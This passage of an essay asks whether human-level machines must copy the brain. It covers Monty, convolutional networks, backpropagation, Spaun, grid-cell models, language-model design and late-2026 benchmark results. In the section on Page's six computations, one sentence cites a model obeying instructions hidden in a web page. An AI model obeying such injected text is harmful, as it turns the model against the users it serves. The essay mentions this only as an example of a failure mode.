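The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Hawkins's company Numenta, has turned the theory into a working system named Monty. In 2025 Niels Leadholm, Viviane Clay and colleagues tested it on 77 simulated household objects. Monty learned an object's shape by moving a sensor over its surface, and could then recognise the object and judge which way it was turned. It could learn new objects without losing the old ones, and it used much less computing than the deep networks they compared it with. The theory predicts these advantages. But the researchers rightly describe the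 system as early-stage, and after twenty years of work, recognising household objects in a simulation is modest evidence that Hawkins has found the principle behind human intelligence.

### From the visual cortex to convolutional networks

Borrowing from the brain has worked best in computer vision. Convolutional networks, the programs that transformed image recognition, take several ideas from the visual cortex.

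Hubel and Wiesel called the cells that respond to an edge at one angle in one place "simple" cells. They also found "complex" cells, which respond to an edge at a particular angle even if the edge shifts position slightly. They suggested that a complex cell combines signals from several simple cells that respond to the same angle in neighbouring places. In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into a program he named the neocognitron, with alternating layers of units modelled on the two kinds of cell.

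A strip of five pixels shows how the layers work. If their brightness values are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, there is an edge between the third pixel and the fourth. A detector that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour gives 0, 0, 1, 0, responding only at the edge. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the strip becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and the responses become 0, 1, 0, 0. A second unit that takes the largest of the four responses gives 1 both times so, like a complex cell, it detects the edge in either position. Engineers call this second operation pooling.

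In a real picture the detector covers a small square patch. Its response at position $(i,j)$ is

$$s_{ij} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\, x_{i+a,\,j+b}\Bigr),$$

where $x$ is the brightness of each pixel and the weights $w_{ab}$ determine which pattern the detector prefers. The weights are the same at every position, and sliding one set of weights across a picture in this way is the operation called convolution. Later layers apply the same two operations to the output of earlier ones, so that edges combine into corners and curves, and those into wheels or faces.

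These choices greatly reduce how many weights the network has to learn. A picture of 200 by 200 pixels has 40,000 pixels in total. If a layer had 40,000 units, each connected to every pixel, it would need 1.6 billion weights. Restricting each unit to a patch of 5 by 5 pixels cuts this to a million, and making all the units share their weights cuts it to 25 for each kind of detector.

Stanford HAI traces four features of these networks to the brain. Their depth is based on the chain of visual areas, convolution on the visual cortex's layout as a map of the scene, and pooling on simple and complex cells. The fourth is normalisation, which adjusts a unit's response according to the activity of its neighbours. But the engineers changed what they borrowed. Convolution applies the same weights across the whole image, while two neurons on opposite sides of the visual cortex have no known way of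 keeping their synapses identical.

The principles were also not enough without a good training method. Yann LeCun and his colleagues supplied one in 1989, when they trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits from American post codes. In 2012 a much larger network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an annual contest to sort photographs into a thousand categories. With five guesses per photograph, it was wrong 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning network combined a design partly drawn from neuroscience with a million labelled pictures, fast graphics processors, and a training method that did not come from studying the brain.

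### Real borrowing and hindsight

That training method is backpropagation, which works out how much each weight in a network contributed to an error. Take the smallest possible chain, with an input $x$, a middle unit $h$, an output $y$ and a correct answer $t$:

$$h = w_1 x, \qquad y = w_2 h, \qquad E = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-t)^2.$$

Calculus gives the effect of each weight on the error $E$:

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_2} = (y-t)\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial w_1} = (y-t)\,w_2\,x.$$

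If $x=1$, $w_1=2$, $w_2=3$ and $t=5$, the output is 6, which is 1 too high, and the effects of $w_1$ and $w_2$ are 3 and 2. The program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. If each step is one hundredth of the weight's effect, the weights become 1.97 and 2.98 and the output falls to about 5.87. Repeating this over millions of examples trains the network.

The formula for $w_1$ contains $w_2$, so the program needs the strength of the second connection to correct the first. A synapse in a brain has access only to what is around it, such as the activity of the two cells it joins and chemicals that signal reward. Stanford HAI illustrates the problem with a tennis player who sees that she has hit the ball badly. She sees this hundreds of milliseconds after the mistake, and nobody knows how her brain then finds which of its 100 trillion synapses to change.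 In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found that artificial networks can still learn when the error signals travel back through fixed random connections, so the brain may not need the exact strengths of distant synapses. This makes it more plausible that the brain uses something like backpropagation, but it isn't evidence that it does.

The most important method in modern AI is therefore a poor example of a principle taken from the brain. Other cases are easy to misjudge because people notice a likeness later and remember it as the origin. Stanford HAI lists dropout among brain-inspired techniques. Dropout switches off random units during training so that a network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them, and neurons are also unreliable. But when Nitish Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues described dropout at length in 2014, they cited a theory about why sexual reproduction evolved as a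 motivation.

In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues found that networks that were good at recognising objects also predicted the activity of cells in a monkey's higher visual areas, though nobody had trained the networks to do that. This suggests that the task pushes brains and machines towards similar solutions. But it supports the optimistic position less than the neocognitron does, because the builders had not used those facts about the brain to make the networks work.

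### Eliasmith's fifty years

Chris Eliasmith, a neuroscientist and philosopher at the University of Waterloo, made one of the most specific optimistic forecasts. In *On the Eve of Artificial Minds*, Eliasmith (2015) predicted that machines would reach human-level intelligence and physical ability in about fifty years. He thought that brain-based methods would succeed where earlier AI had failed, and that builders did not need to understand the brain completely, just as aircraft designers did not need to understand birds completely.

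His main exhibit was Spaun, a model that he and his colleagues published in 2012. It has 2.5 million simple spiking neurons and about 8 billion connections, which they divided among some 20 brain areas. It sees images of digits through a single simulated eye and answers by writing with a simulated arm. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part II* (2021) lists its eight tasks:

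- copying the look of a handwritten digit;
- recognising digits;
- learning which of three gambling options pays best;
- remembering a list;
- counting;
- answering questions about a list;
- picking up a rule from a few examples and applying it to a new case;
- completing abstract patterns.

The same model does all eight in any order, without changes between them.

Spaun stores a list by a method that also explains some of its mistakes. It represents each digit and each position as a long string of numbers, or vector. An operation called circular convolution, written $\circledast$, binds two vectors into one of the same length. The list 4, 2, 7 becomes

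$$L = P_1 \circledast \mathrm{FOUR} + P_2 \circledast \mathrm{TWO} + P_3 \circledast \mathrm{SEVEN}.$$

To recall the second digit, the model binds $L$ to an approximate inverse of $P_2$. The result is TWO plus noise from the other items, so longer lists are harder to recall, as they are for people.

Eliasmith, Gosmann and Choo (2016) report in *BioSpaun* that Spaun recognised 94% of handwritten digits. Its errors on lists depended on a digit's position much as people's do, and its counting times, like people's, grew with the number of steps. It also solved pattern puzzles, similar to those in a standard intelligence test, about as often as people. These matches are good evidence that a small set of mechanisms can produce several kinds of behaviour. But everything Spaun does concerns digits, and its builders had to decide what each area computes. Their software finds connection strengths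 that make spiking neurons carry out a computation the researcher specifies, but it doesn't reveal which computations the brain performs.

Markram dismissed Spaun as "not a brain model" because its neurons were so simple. Eliasmith and colleagues answered him by replacing the neurons in one visual area with detailed ones, each with 20 compartments and nine kinds of ion channel. Accuracy stayed at 94%. They then simulated a drug that blocks sodium channels. Blocking half the channels did little harm, but blocking 72% reduced the model to guessing. The unchanged accuracy supports the view that Spaun's abilities don't depend on cellular detail. It isn't very surprising, though, because the software chooses connection strengths to suit whatever neurons it is given.

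In *Future Games*, a commentary published with *On the Eve of Artificial Minds*, Hill (2015) reconstructed Eliasmith's forecast as a formal argument, while allowing that he had not meant it as one. On her reading, technology alone will not produce a brain-like model, and any such model will need both technology and biologically inspired hardware, so the two together will be enough. This does not follow, because two things can both be necessary without being enough, just as a cake may need sugar as well as flour and eggs. Hill also complained that Eliasmith offered no test for having a mind except whether people find a machine's behaviour convincing.

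In *Mind Games*, Eliasmith (2015) replied, correctly, that Hill had accused him of circular reasoning but that her reconstruction showed a different fallacy. He offered a valid version of his argument: good theory plus the technology to implement it will produce an artificial mind, the theory is already good and improving, and the technology will arrive within fifty years. He also denied being a behaviourist, saying that he studies mechanisms down to single neurons because they help to identify the right algorithms. Human-level intelligence is a matter of ability, so Hill's point about missing ingredients matters more here than the dispute over minds. The valid version assumes that the theory is good enough, which is what optimists and pessimists disagree about. Eliasmith wrote that perhaps the most fragile part of his prediction was the expectation that hard problems of algorithms and integration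 would be solved.

Nobody can check the forecast until about 2065, but some of its supporting claims can be checked now. Eliasmith expected the number of neurons that hardware can simulate to grow tenfold every five years. He also reported that some teams using neuromorphic chips, which imitate spiking neurons in silicon, expected to run billions of neurons in real time within three or four years. In 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, which it called the world's largest neuromorphic system, with 1.15 billion neurons. Spaun grew more slowly, to about six million neurons in a 2018 version. Eliasmith also thought neuromorphic chips would probably become the standard hardware for artificial agents, but today's leading AI systems run on graphics processors and similar conventional chips.

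Eliasmith's view of what would drive progress has held up less well. In 2015 he was not convinced that scaling up backpropagation would be enough, and he thought critics who said the same of huge amounts of data were probably right. Since then, the largest gains have come from using backpropagation to train very big networks on huge amounts of text. If machines reach human-level intelligence well before 2065, he will have been too cautious about the date and mostly wrong about how they would get there.

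### The NeuroAI programme

In a 2023 article in *Nature Communications*, Zador and 26 colleagues argued more broadly for borrowing from brains. The group included Hawkins and LeCun, as well as Kording and Sejnowski, who had disagreed over what the chip experiment showed. They called their programme NeuroAI and argued that researchers should study the abilities humans share with other animals, such as moving around and coping with unexpected events. These abilities evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while language is recent. They proposed an "embodied Turing test" as the goal, in which an artificial animal has to behave as well as the real one, so that an artificial beaver, for instance, would have to build a dam.

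One argument for NeuroAI is that brains learn from much less experience than machines do. Stanford HAI calculates that a person would have to play 450 games of Go a day for thirty years to match the 4.9 million games that the program AlphaGo Zero played against itself. This is probably because animals are born with useful structure, whereas engineers usually start a network with random weights. Stanford HAI concluded in 2018 that starting from random weights was probably not a feasible way to reach more general human-like intelligence. That conclusion now looks too strong, since language models also start from random weights and have become far more general than the systems of 2018. But they still learn less efficiently than people, since they read vastly more words than any child hears.

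So far NeuroAI has done more for neuroscience than for AI. In 2025 Roman Vaxenburg, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues published a physics simulation of a fruit fly's whole body, which artificial networks learned to make walk and fly along realistic paths. This is a step towards an embodied Turing test for a fly. But the networks are standard ones trained by trial and error, so the team used AI to study an animal and did not make a machine more capable by adding a principle from the fly's brain. Monty is closer to the programme's goal.

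### Which principles matter

Critics of the third step can accept that the brain works by a limited number of principles and still point out that nobody knows beforehand which ones matter. Brains use spikes, run on 20 watts and have specialised modules. Each synapse contains a network of chemical reactions involving hundreds of types of molecule. Stanford HAI reports theoretical work suggesting that this complexity helps synapses hold more memories, and thinks AI performs worse because it ignores this. Others regard the complexity as biological mess. Eliasmith listed glial cells, gene activity and quantum effects as things he might have been wrong to leave out, though he doubted it.

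One hopeful answer is that builders needn't choose, because a network trained on a task the brain performs may develop the brain's solution by itself. Grid cells seemed to be the best example.

A grid cell fires whenever an animal is at any of many places that form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. Most researchers think these cells help with path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements, as a person does when crossing a dark room. Grid cells come in groups called modules. The cells in a module share one pattern, shifted by different amounts, and each module's pattern has its own spacing.

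*If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) explains why this arrangement is clever. A simplified version on a straight line has three modules that repeat every 3, 4 and 5 steps, using 12 cells in total. At step 17, the active cells are number 2 in the first module, 1 in the second and 2 in the third (the remainders when 17 is divided by 3, 4 and 5). At step 18, each module moves to its next cell, giving 0, 2 and 3. The rule for moving is the same everywhere, and the 12 cells give a different combination for each of 60 places. With one cell for each place, they could mark only 12.

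From 2018, several teams reported that artificial networks trained on path integration developed grid-like units. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. They reported that such networks develop hexagonal grids if their units cannot have negative activity.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to track position in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide. They varied the design, the learning method and the form in which each network had to report its position. Most networks learned to locate themselves to within 10 centimetres. Few developed anything like a grid cell, even though a single grid-like unit was enough for a network to count as having done so.

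The form of the report made the difference. Grids did not appear when the networks gave coordinates, or when each output unit was most active at one place and faded smoothly with distance. They appeared when each output unit had a peak of activity surrounded by a ring of suppression. Such a target has roughly the shape

$$f(d) = \alpha_E\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma_E^2} - \alpha_I\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma_I^2},$$

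where $d$ is the distance from the unit's preferred place, the first term is the peak and the second is the wider suppression. Subtracting one bump from the other favours patterns that repeat at a particular spacing, so the researchers had in effect put the grid into the answers they trained the network to give. The brain's place cells, which those outputs were supposed to represent, do not have the ring. Even with the favoured target, nearly all the networks produced only one spacing, which the researchers' settings determined, whereas real animals have several.

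Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) did not accept that this undermined their work. In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, they answered that their theory had already specified the conditions for grids, and that grids appear reliably under those conditions and not otherwise. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) replied in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that this answer concedes the main point, because the theory describes the chosen targets and not path integration. Simple networks that receive no information about movement also develop grids when trained on those targets. Schaeffer and colleagues added that, for one version of the target, grids appeared only occasionally even within the range of settings where the theory predicts them.

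Schaeffer and colleagues have the stronger argument in this exchange. A theory that correctly predicts which targets produce grids is useful, but it doesn't support the claim that learning to path integrate is enough to produce them.

More recent work supports part of the original idea. According to Dorrell and Whittington, networks reliably develop grid cells when the task combines path integration and a good code for position with biological limits, such as activity that stays low and never goes below zero. Path integration matters because without it the grids within a module point in different directions, whereas real ones line up. To produce several modules, training must also reward the network for distinguishing places it still confuses. Only two models have produced aligned modules this way without building them in. Dorrell, Whittington and their colleagues built one of them, so they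 are not neutral judges. They acknowledge that it is still unclear exactly which constraints are necessary. In some standard networks, other cells do the path integration and the grid cells are unnecessary.

A peer reviewer of the eLife version of *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* objected that models of this kind often try to establish both what grid cells are for and which biological limits matter. A model that produces grids is evidence about either one if researchers already know the other. When they are unsure of both, they can adjust their assumptions about one to save their claim about the other.

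That is a serious problem for the third step of the optimistic argument. Everyone knew what pattern to look for in this case, and it still took years of dispute to work out which ingredients produce it. Nobody has a comparable pattern to look for in human reasoning.

An engineer might be more optimistic about the 11,000 networks, because most of them learned the task without the brain's solution, and grid cells may be optional for a machine. But the arena was only 2.2 metres wide, and having several grid spacings helps most over large distances. A principle that makes no difference in a small test may matter a great deal in a harder one, and builders may not find out until they run the harder test.

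## Whether human-level machines need to resemble the brain

Networks that keep track of their position without grid cells are a small piece of evidence against the pessimists' first premise, that a machine as intelligent as a human must reproduce how the human brain works. People often assume this premise without stating it. In Hurt's *We Aren't Sure If (Or When) Artificial Intelligence Will Surpass the Human Mind* (2022), the robotics engineer Shane Saunderson doubts that people are ten years from understanding their own intelligence, "let alone replicating it", as if they had to understand it before they could replicate it.

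Optimists can also accept the premise that human-level machines must resemble the brain. Their position is only that the brain's principles are enough, so someone who builds machines out of model cortical columns can hold it and also believe that nothing else will work. If the premise is false, the pessimists' argument fails. The optimists could still be right, but borrowing from the brain would be only one way to build a human-level machine.

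### The comparison with flight

The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Hurt also interviewed, thinks people will probably build artificial general intelligence before they work out how brains work, just as they built aeroplanes before they worked out how birds fly. In an interview that Mind Matters (2022) discusses, he argued that evolution had to make both flight and thought extremely energy-efficient, while engineers can use as much energy as they need. The natural design may therefore be much more intricate than necessary.

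The history fits his claim fairly well. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but Ludwig Prandtl published his theory of how a wing of finite length produces lift only at the end of the First World War. Animal flight took longer to explain. In 1996, Charles Ellington and colleagues explained that a hawkmoth gets enough lift to stay up because a small whirl of air clings to the front edge of each wing. Passengers had been travelling in jets for more than forty years by then.

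But the early builders did look at birds. *Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms* describes the path to flight as a rough intuition from bird wings, then a crude model, then a crude machine that its builders improved along with the theory. Wilbur Wright noticed that buzzards keep their balance by twisting their wing tips, and the brothers controlled their aircraft by twisting its wings, though they did not copy the flapping or the feathers. This history is evidence that builders did not need a full account of birds, but it also supports borrowing a principle or two from nature.

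Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* uses the comparison with flight to answer people who list differences between brains and artificial networks, such as the brain's ability to give a region a new job after an injury. An imaginary sceptic about flying machines similarly points out that birds flap while the machines have propellers, and that birds may sense and use tiny eddies between their feathers. Aeroplanes fly despite these differences. This is a good reply to a bare list, but it relies partly on hindsight, because we now know that flight doesn't require feathers but don't yet know whether human-level intelligence requires something like glial cells.

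More importantly, the comparison fails because flight has one clear measure of success, while intelligence has many. In 1903, twelve seconds in the air were enough to show that the Wright brothers' machine could stay up under control. Aeroplanes fly faster and carry more than any bird, and they are useful even though they can't land on a twig, find their own food or raise young. Asking for human-level intelligence is more like asking for an aircraft that does everything a bird does. Brooks notes that most aircraft in the twentieth century still needed a pilot on board, and he expects AI to need people for many decades too.

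### How a language model works

The strongest general systems today are large language models. OpenAI and its closest rivals no longer publish full designs, but in 2024 Meta described the design of Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion adjustable weights in 126 layers. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of about 128,000. It first turns each token into a list of 16,384 numbers.

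Each layer then changes these lists in two steps. The first, called attention, mixes in information from earlier tokens. For token $i$, the share that comes from token $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}.$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are lists of $d$ numbers that the layer calculates from the two tokens, and their product is large when token $j$ is relevant to token $i$. In Kassan's example, a committee refused a group a permit because "they" feared violence. Suppose the text continues "The people who were afraid were the". At the last word, the scores (the exponents in the formula) might be 2 for "committee" and 0 for "group". If these were the only earlier words, their shares would be $e^2/(e^2+1) \approx 0.88$ and 0.12, so the model would probably continue with "committee". In the second step, each token's list passes separately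 through a small network of simple units. After the last layer, the program gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one, adds it to the text and begins again.

Training starts with random weights and a vast amount of text. The program hides the next token, makes its prediction, and calculates the error

$$L = -\ln p,$$

where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.25 gives an error of 1.39, and 0.5 gives 0.69. Backpropagation then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Meta did this with more than 15 trillion tokens. Developers afterwards train a model on answers that people have rated, and on problems in fields such as mathematics where a program can check the result. Models with a lot of the latter training write out long stretches of working before they answer.

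Compared with a brain, the result looks like this:

| | Language model | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Simple units that add up weighted inputs | Neurons, which do this and much else |
| Store of knowledge | Mostly the weights (405 billion in Llama 3.1) | Mostly the synapses (at least 100 trillion) |
| Signals | Numbers that pass through the layers once per token | Spikes that travel round loops all the time |
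| Method of learning | Backpropagation | Unknown in detail |
| Time of learning | Before release, after which the weights normally stay fixed | Throughout life |
| Words encountered | Trillions | Perhaps 100 million by the early teens |
| Power | Many processors, at hundreds of watts each | About 20 watts |
| Copies | Exact and cheap | None |

The similarities are in the first two rows. They matter because this way of storing knowledge comes from early models of neurons, and it succeeded where Cyc's hand-written rules failed. Nearly all the other rows show differences.

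The networks may also resemble the brain in what they learn. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found that the models best at predicting the next word were also best at predicting brain activity in people reading or listening. But Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues showed in 2024 that some of these results depended on how researchers had split their data. On one widely used set of recordings, a predictor based only on which moments were close together in time did better than the language models. It is hard to say how much of the likeness remains.

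### Less like a brain, and better

Geoffrey Hinton helped to develop backpropagation and spent much of his career hoping that artificial networks would explain the brain. He called that effort a failure in a 2024 lecture in Dublin, according to Analytics India Magazine's *AI Likely to Outsmart Us Before We Decode the Brain*. He also said he had "stopped believing that if you make them more like brains, they'll get better." He thought it quite possible that machines would be smarter than people before anyone understood the brain.

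Hinton's main reason is that digital networks can share what they learn. If a thousand copies of a network are each trained on a different set of books, each copy can compute how its weights should change, and the program can apply the average of those changes to every copy. Each copy then learns from all the books. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so one person's synaptic strengths would be useless in another person's brain. They have to share what they know by talking. Hinton accepts that digital machines use far more energy than brains, but he argues that a machine may learn more than a person because it isn't built like one. That explains how a language model can store more facts than any living person knows, but it doesn't show that the model can do everything people do.

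Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machines that learn from reward, made a broader argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that over seventy years of AI research, researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their systems. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power later outperformed these systems, as massive search did in chess and statistical learning did in speech recognition. Sutton concluded that researchers should stop building the contents of minds into machines and build in only methods that let machines find those contents themselves.

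He got another example from computer vision a year later. The layout of convolutional networks was partly taken from the visual cortex, and in 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google replaced most of it with the attention method from language models. The new network did slightly worse than a convolutional one when trained on about a million pictures but as well or better when trained on 300 million, so the layout borrowed from the cortex had worked as a substitute for data.

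Brooks replied to Sutton within days that people still supply the ingenuity, now by designing the network and assembling the data. He has a point, but that work is mostly engineering and uses very little knowledge of the brain. A better reason for caution is that Sutton's examples are problems with a clear score, such as winning a game, where a machine can measure its own improvement. Sutton also doesn't think that language models prove him right. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they imitate what people say and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions, and that he expected systems that do learn this way to overtake them.

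### Test results in late 2026

Broad tests on unfamiliar problems give the best evidence about the first premise. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games assume very little prior knowledge, so it is hard to do well by remembering text.

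ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. The Standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes down. With a harness that also preserved the model's hidden working between moves, Astra scored 99.9%. Press reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, but that model had used the Standard harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large rise for models released two months apart.

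Newer models have since scored higher. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that ARC Prize announced on 4 December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness with 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that harness and 100% on the more generous one. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 97%. These scores apparently come from the more generous harness, since the list gives the original Astra's higher score.

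The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future human-level system should pass under it. The other harness seems fairer for comparing machines with people, because the human testers kept their memories between moves.

About 500 members of the public tried the games, and ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among only the people who finished it. With the generous harness, Astra needed fewer actions than this on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from machines. It also states that humans can solve every game, but not everyone can. In one game in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, only two of twelve testers completed all six levels. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average tester would have scored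 48%, but OpenAI has an interest in the result, and the estimate is probably for the public games rather than the ones behind the 62.7%. Still, on this test the best models are now at least as good as an ordinary person.

ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of what people do for a living. A measure closer to ordinary work is how often a model can finish a long task by itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for its own researchers' tasks, sorted by how long a person would need:

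| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These estimates come from OpenAI, which sells the models, and they cover work in its own laboratory. OpenAI says they give a partial picture. Success also varied by the kind of task. The models succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of jobs that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Even by OpenAI's own figures, the models failed at about two-thirds of the tasks that would take most of a working day.

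### Why high scores may not be enough

Yann LeCun, who trained the first convolutional networks to read post codes, is the best-known critic of language models among the people who built modern AI. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that he still did not consider them a viable path to human-level intelligence. He argues that text is a thin record of the world. In lectures he has compared it with what a four-year-old sees in about 16,000 waking hours, if the optic nerves carry some two million bytes a second:

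$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^{6} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}.$$

This is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person many thousands of years to read. LeCun wants machines to learn from video how the world changes, and to plan by trying out actions in an internal model of it. His calculation shows that there is plenty to learn from besides text, but not that anyone needs the extra data. Children born blind miss all of this visual data and grow up with normal intelligence, although they do have touch, sound and a body to move.

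In the same month, Gary Marcus disputed that Astra is AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión. He has argued for decades that neural networks work well on problems similar to their training examples but unreliably on very different ones, and that they also need explicit symbols and rules. The evidence from ARC-AGI-3 is mixed. Astra tracked the games in its own compact algebraic shorthand and, when it had access to a computer, wrote small programs to search mazes and predict patrols. Symbols were useful, as Marcus would expect, but nobody had to build them in.

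Neither LeCun nor Marcus defends the first premise. They think that language models lack something, and both propose to supply it by engineering, with some inspiration from how children and animals learn. A machine that met all their requirements could still work nothing like a brain.

The models' reliability is easier to measure. On a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard, a success rate of 91% per attempt would produce this result, since $0.91^5 \approx 0.62$. An employee who got one figure in eleven wrong, without knowing which, would need a lot of checking. (People make mistakes with spreadsheets too, and the report of this test gives no human score.)

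The models' abilities are also very uneven. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that Anthropic has since cut the proof to 76,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mathematicians still need to confirm that a machine-checked proof proves the intended statement, but if this one holds up, hardly any human could have matched it. In the same month, GPT-6.2 Astra came first of nine language models in a test of controlling a simulated humanoid robot, but Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that none of them got a single item of laundry into the washing machine. Loading a washing machine is hardly an intellectual task, so this failure doesn't count directly against human-level intelligence, but it suggests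 that success at difficult mathematics is a poor guide to what else a system can do.

### What brain research might add

Neuroscience could most plausibly contribute to continual learning. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. The model can use its current input and notes it has written, but it doesn't get better at a job over a month as a new employee would. Simply training it further on new material tends to damage what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

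Brains seem to avoid this partly by making important synapses harder to change. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind turned the idea into a training rule:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2.$$

The first term on the right is the error on the new task. The second is a penalty for moving each weight $\theta_i$ away from its old value $\theta_i^{*}$, and $F_i$ is large if the old task depended heavily on that weight. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. With this rule, one network learned several Atari games in turn without losing its ability to play the earlier ones, although it scored lower than separate networks that each learned one game.

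The brain also appears to replay recent experiences during sleep, which may let the cortex gradually absorb them alongside older memories. Replay also helps machines learn, but the engineer Long-Ji Lin described the technique in 1992, two years before the best-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats. So the evidence that brain research will solve continual learning is limited to a few successes in small networks. No published work shows that these successes are responsible for the abilities of the leading language models.

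Engineers may also get around the problem in a way that doesn't resemble the brain. Faisal reports that in the winning paper of ARC Prize's 2026 competition, a model had a complete record of everything it had seen and done, and could search it with code, which is not how human memory works. This would be a strange way to learn a skill such as playing the violin, but it might be enough for many office jobs.

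Energy is the other obvious candidate. ARC Prize calculates that a tester's brain, at 20 watts, uses about 0.6 cents' worth of electricity in a ninety-minute session of about nine games. Astra's run, which scored 62.7%, cost $26,098. That figure is the price of the whole test and covers much more than electricity, so the two are not strictly comparable, but nobody doubts that brains are far more efficient. Brain-inspired hardware has narrowed the gap for some tasks. IBM's 2023 NorthPole chip, which keeps memory beside the processing units, somewhat as synapses do, ran a standard image-recognition network on about a twenty-fifth of the energy that a comparable graphics processor needed. Better efficiency would make intelligent machines cheaper, but a machine can have human-level intelligence even if it uses far more energy than a brain.

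It is hard to name any finding about the brain that engineers expect to make machines more reliable. Neuroscientists don't know how people tell a memory from a guess, and people often confuse the two.

### Incidental machinery

Page (2026), in *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, argues that builders who study the brain's machinery are looking at the wrong thing. That machinery is the product of one evolutionary history, with all the constraints of biochemistry, so much of what the brain does is incidental to the computations it performs. Page thinks biology's real lesson is a list of six computations that every adaptive system needs:

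- matching effort to demand;
- picking out what matters;
- telling good from bad;
- keeping track of position;
- telling self from non-self;
- adjusting to experience.

He selected them by asking whether each is necessary for survival, appears in lineages that evolved independently, has persisted through evolution, and cannot be reduced to the others. An amoeba has all six, though it has no neurons. He matches common failures of AI systems to missing items on the list. For example, a model that obeys instructions hidden in a web page has failed to distinguish what belongs to it from what doesn't.

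There is good evidence for the first half of this. Bees and mammals both navigate, with very different nervous systems. Crows make tools and solve problems about as well as apes do, without the six-layered cortex that Hawkins considers central to intelligence. Anatomists have, however, found some cortex-like wiring in birds' brains. If evolution can produce similar abilities with different nervous systems, engineers may be able to produce them in other ways too.

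The list itself is much less secure. Page presents it as a working hypothesis and admits that engineers already have explanations for the failures he discusses. His claim that language models use the same amount of computation on easy and hard questions is true of a single token, but current models can generate more intermediate steps for a harder problem. He acknowledges this but objects that developers added the ability afterwards, which seems irrelevant if it works. And if an amoeba performs all six computations, they can't be what separates it from a person. The list might describe what a machine needs to look after itself, but it covers little of what a machine needs to do a lawyer's job.

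### How much of the premise survives

If "reproduce how the brain works" means copying its neurons and synapses, the first premise now has very little support. Machines with nearly none of that hardware can hold a conversation, write software, and learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people who finish it. Many people once expected these abilities to require something much closer to a human mind. Nobody has strictly refuted the premise, though, because no machine yet does the full range of human intellectual tasks, and a pessimist can say that the remaining tasks are the ones that need a brain.

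The claim that machines need the brain's procedures is harder to dismiss. People may be able to learn for a lifetime from so little experience only because the brain uses a particular method, and engineers may get no further until they find it. Continual learning is the best example, since machines do lag behind people at it and brains show that it is possible. But other methods may also work, as the networks without grid cells suggest, and nobody has yet identified an intellectual task that requires the brain's procedure.

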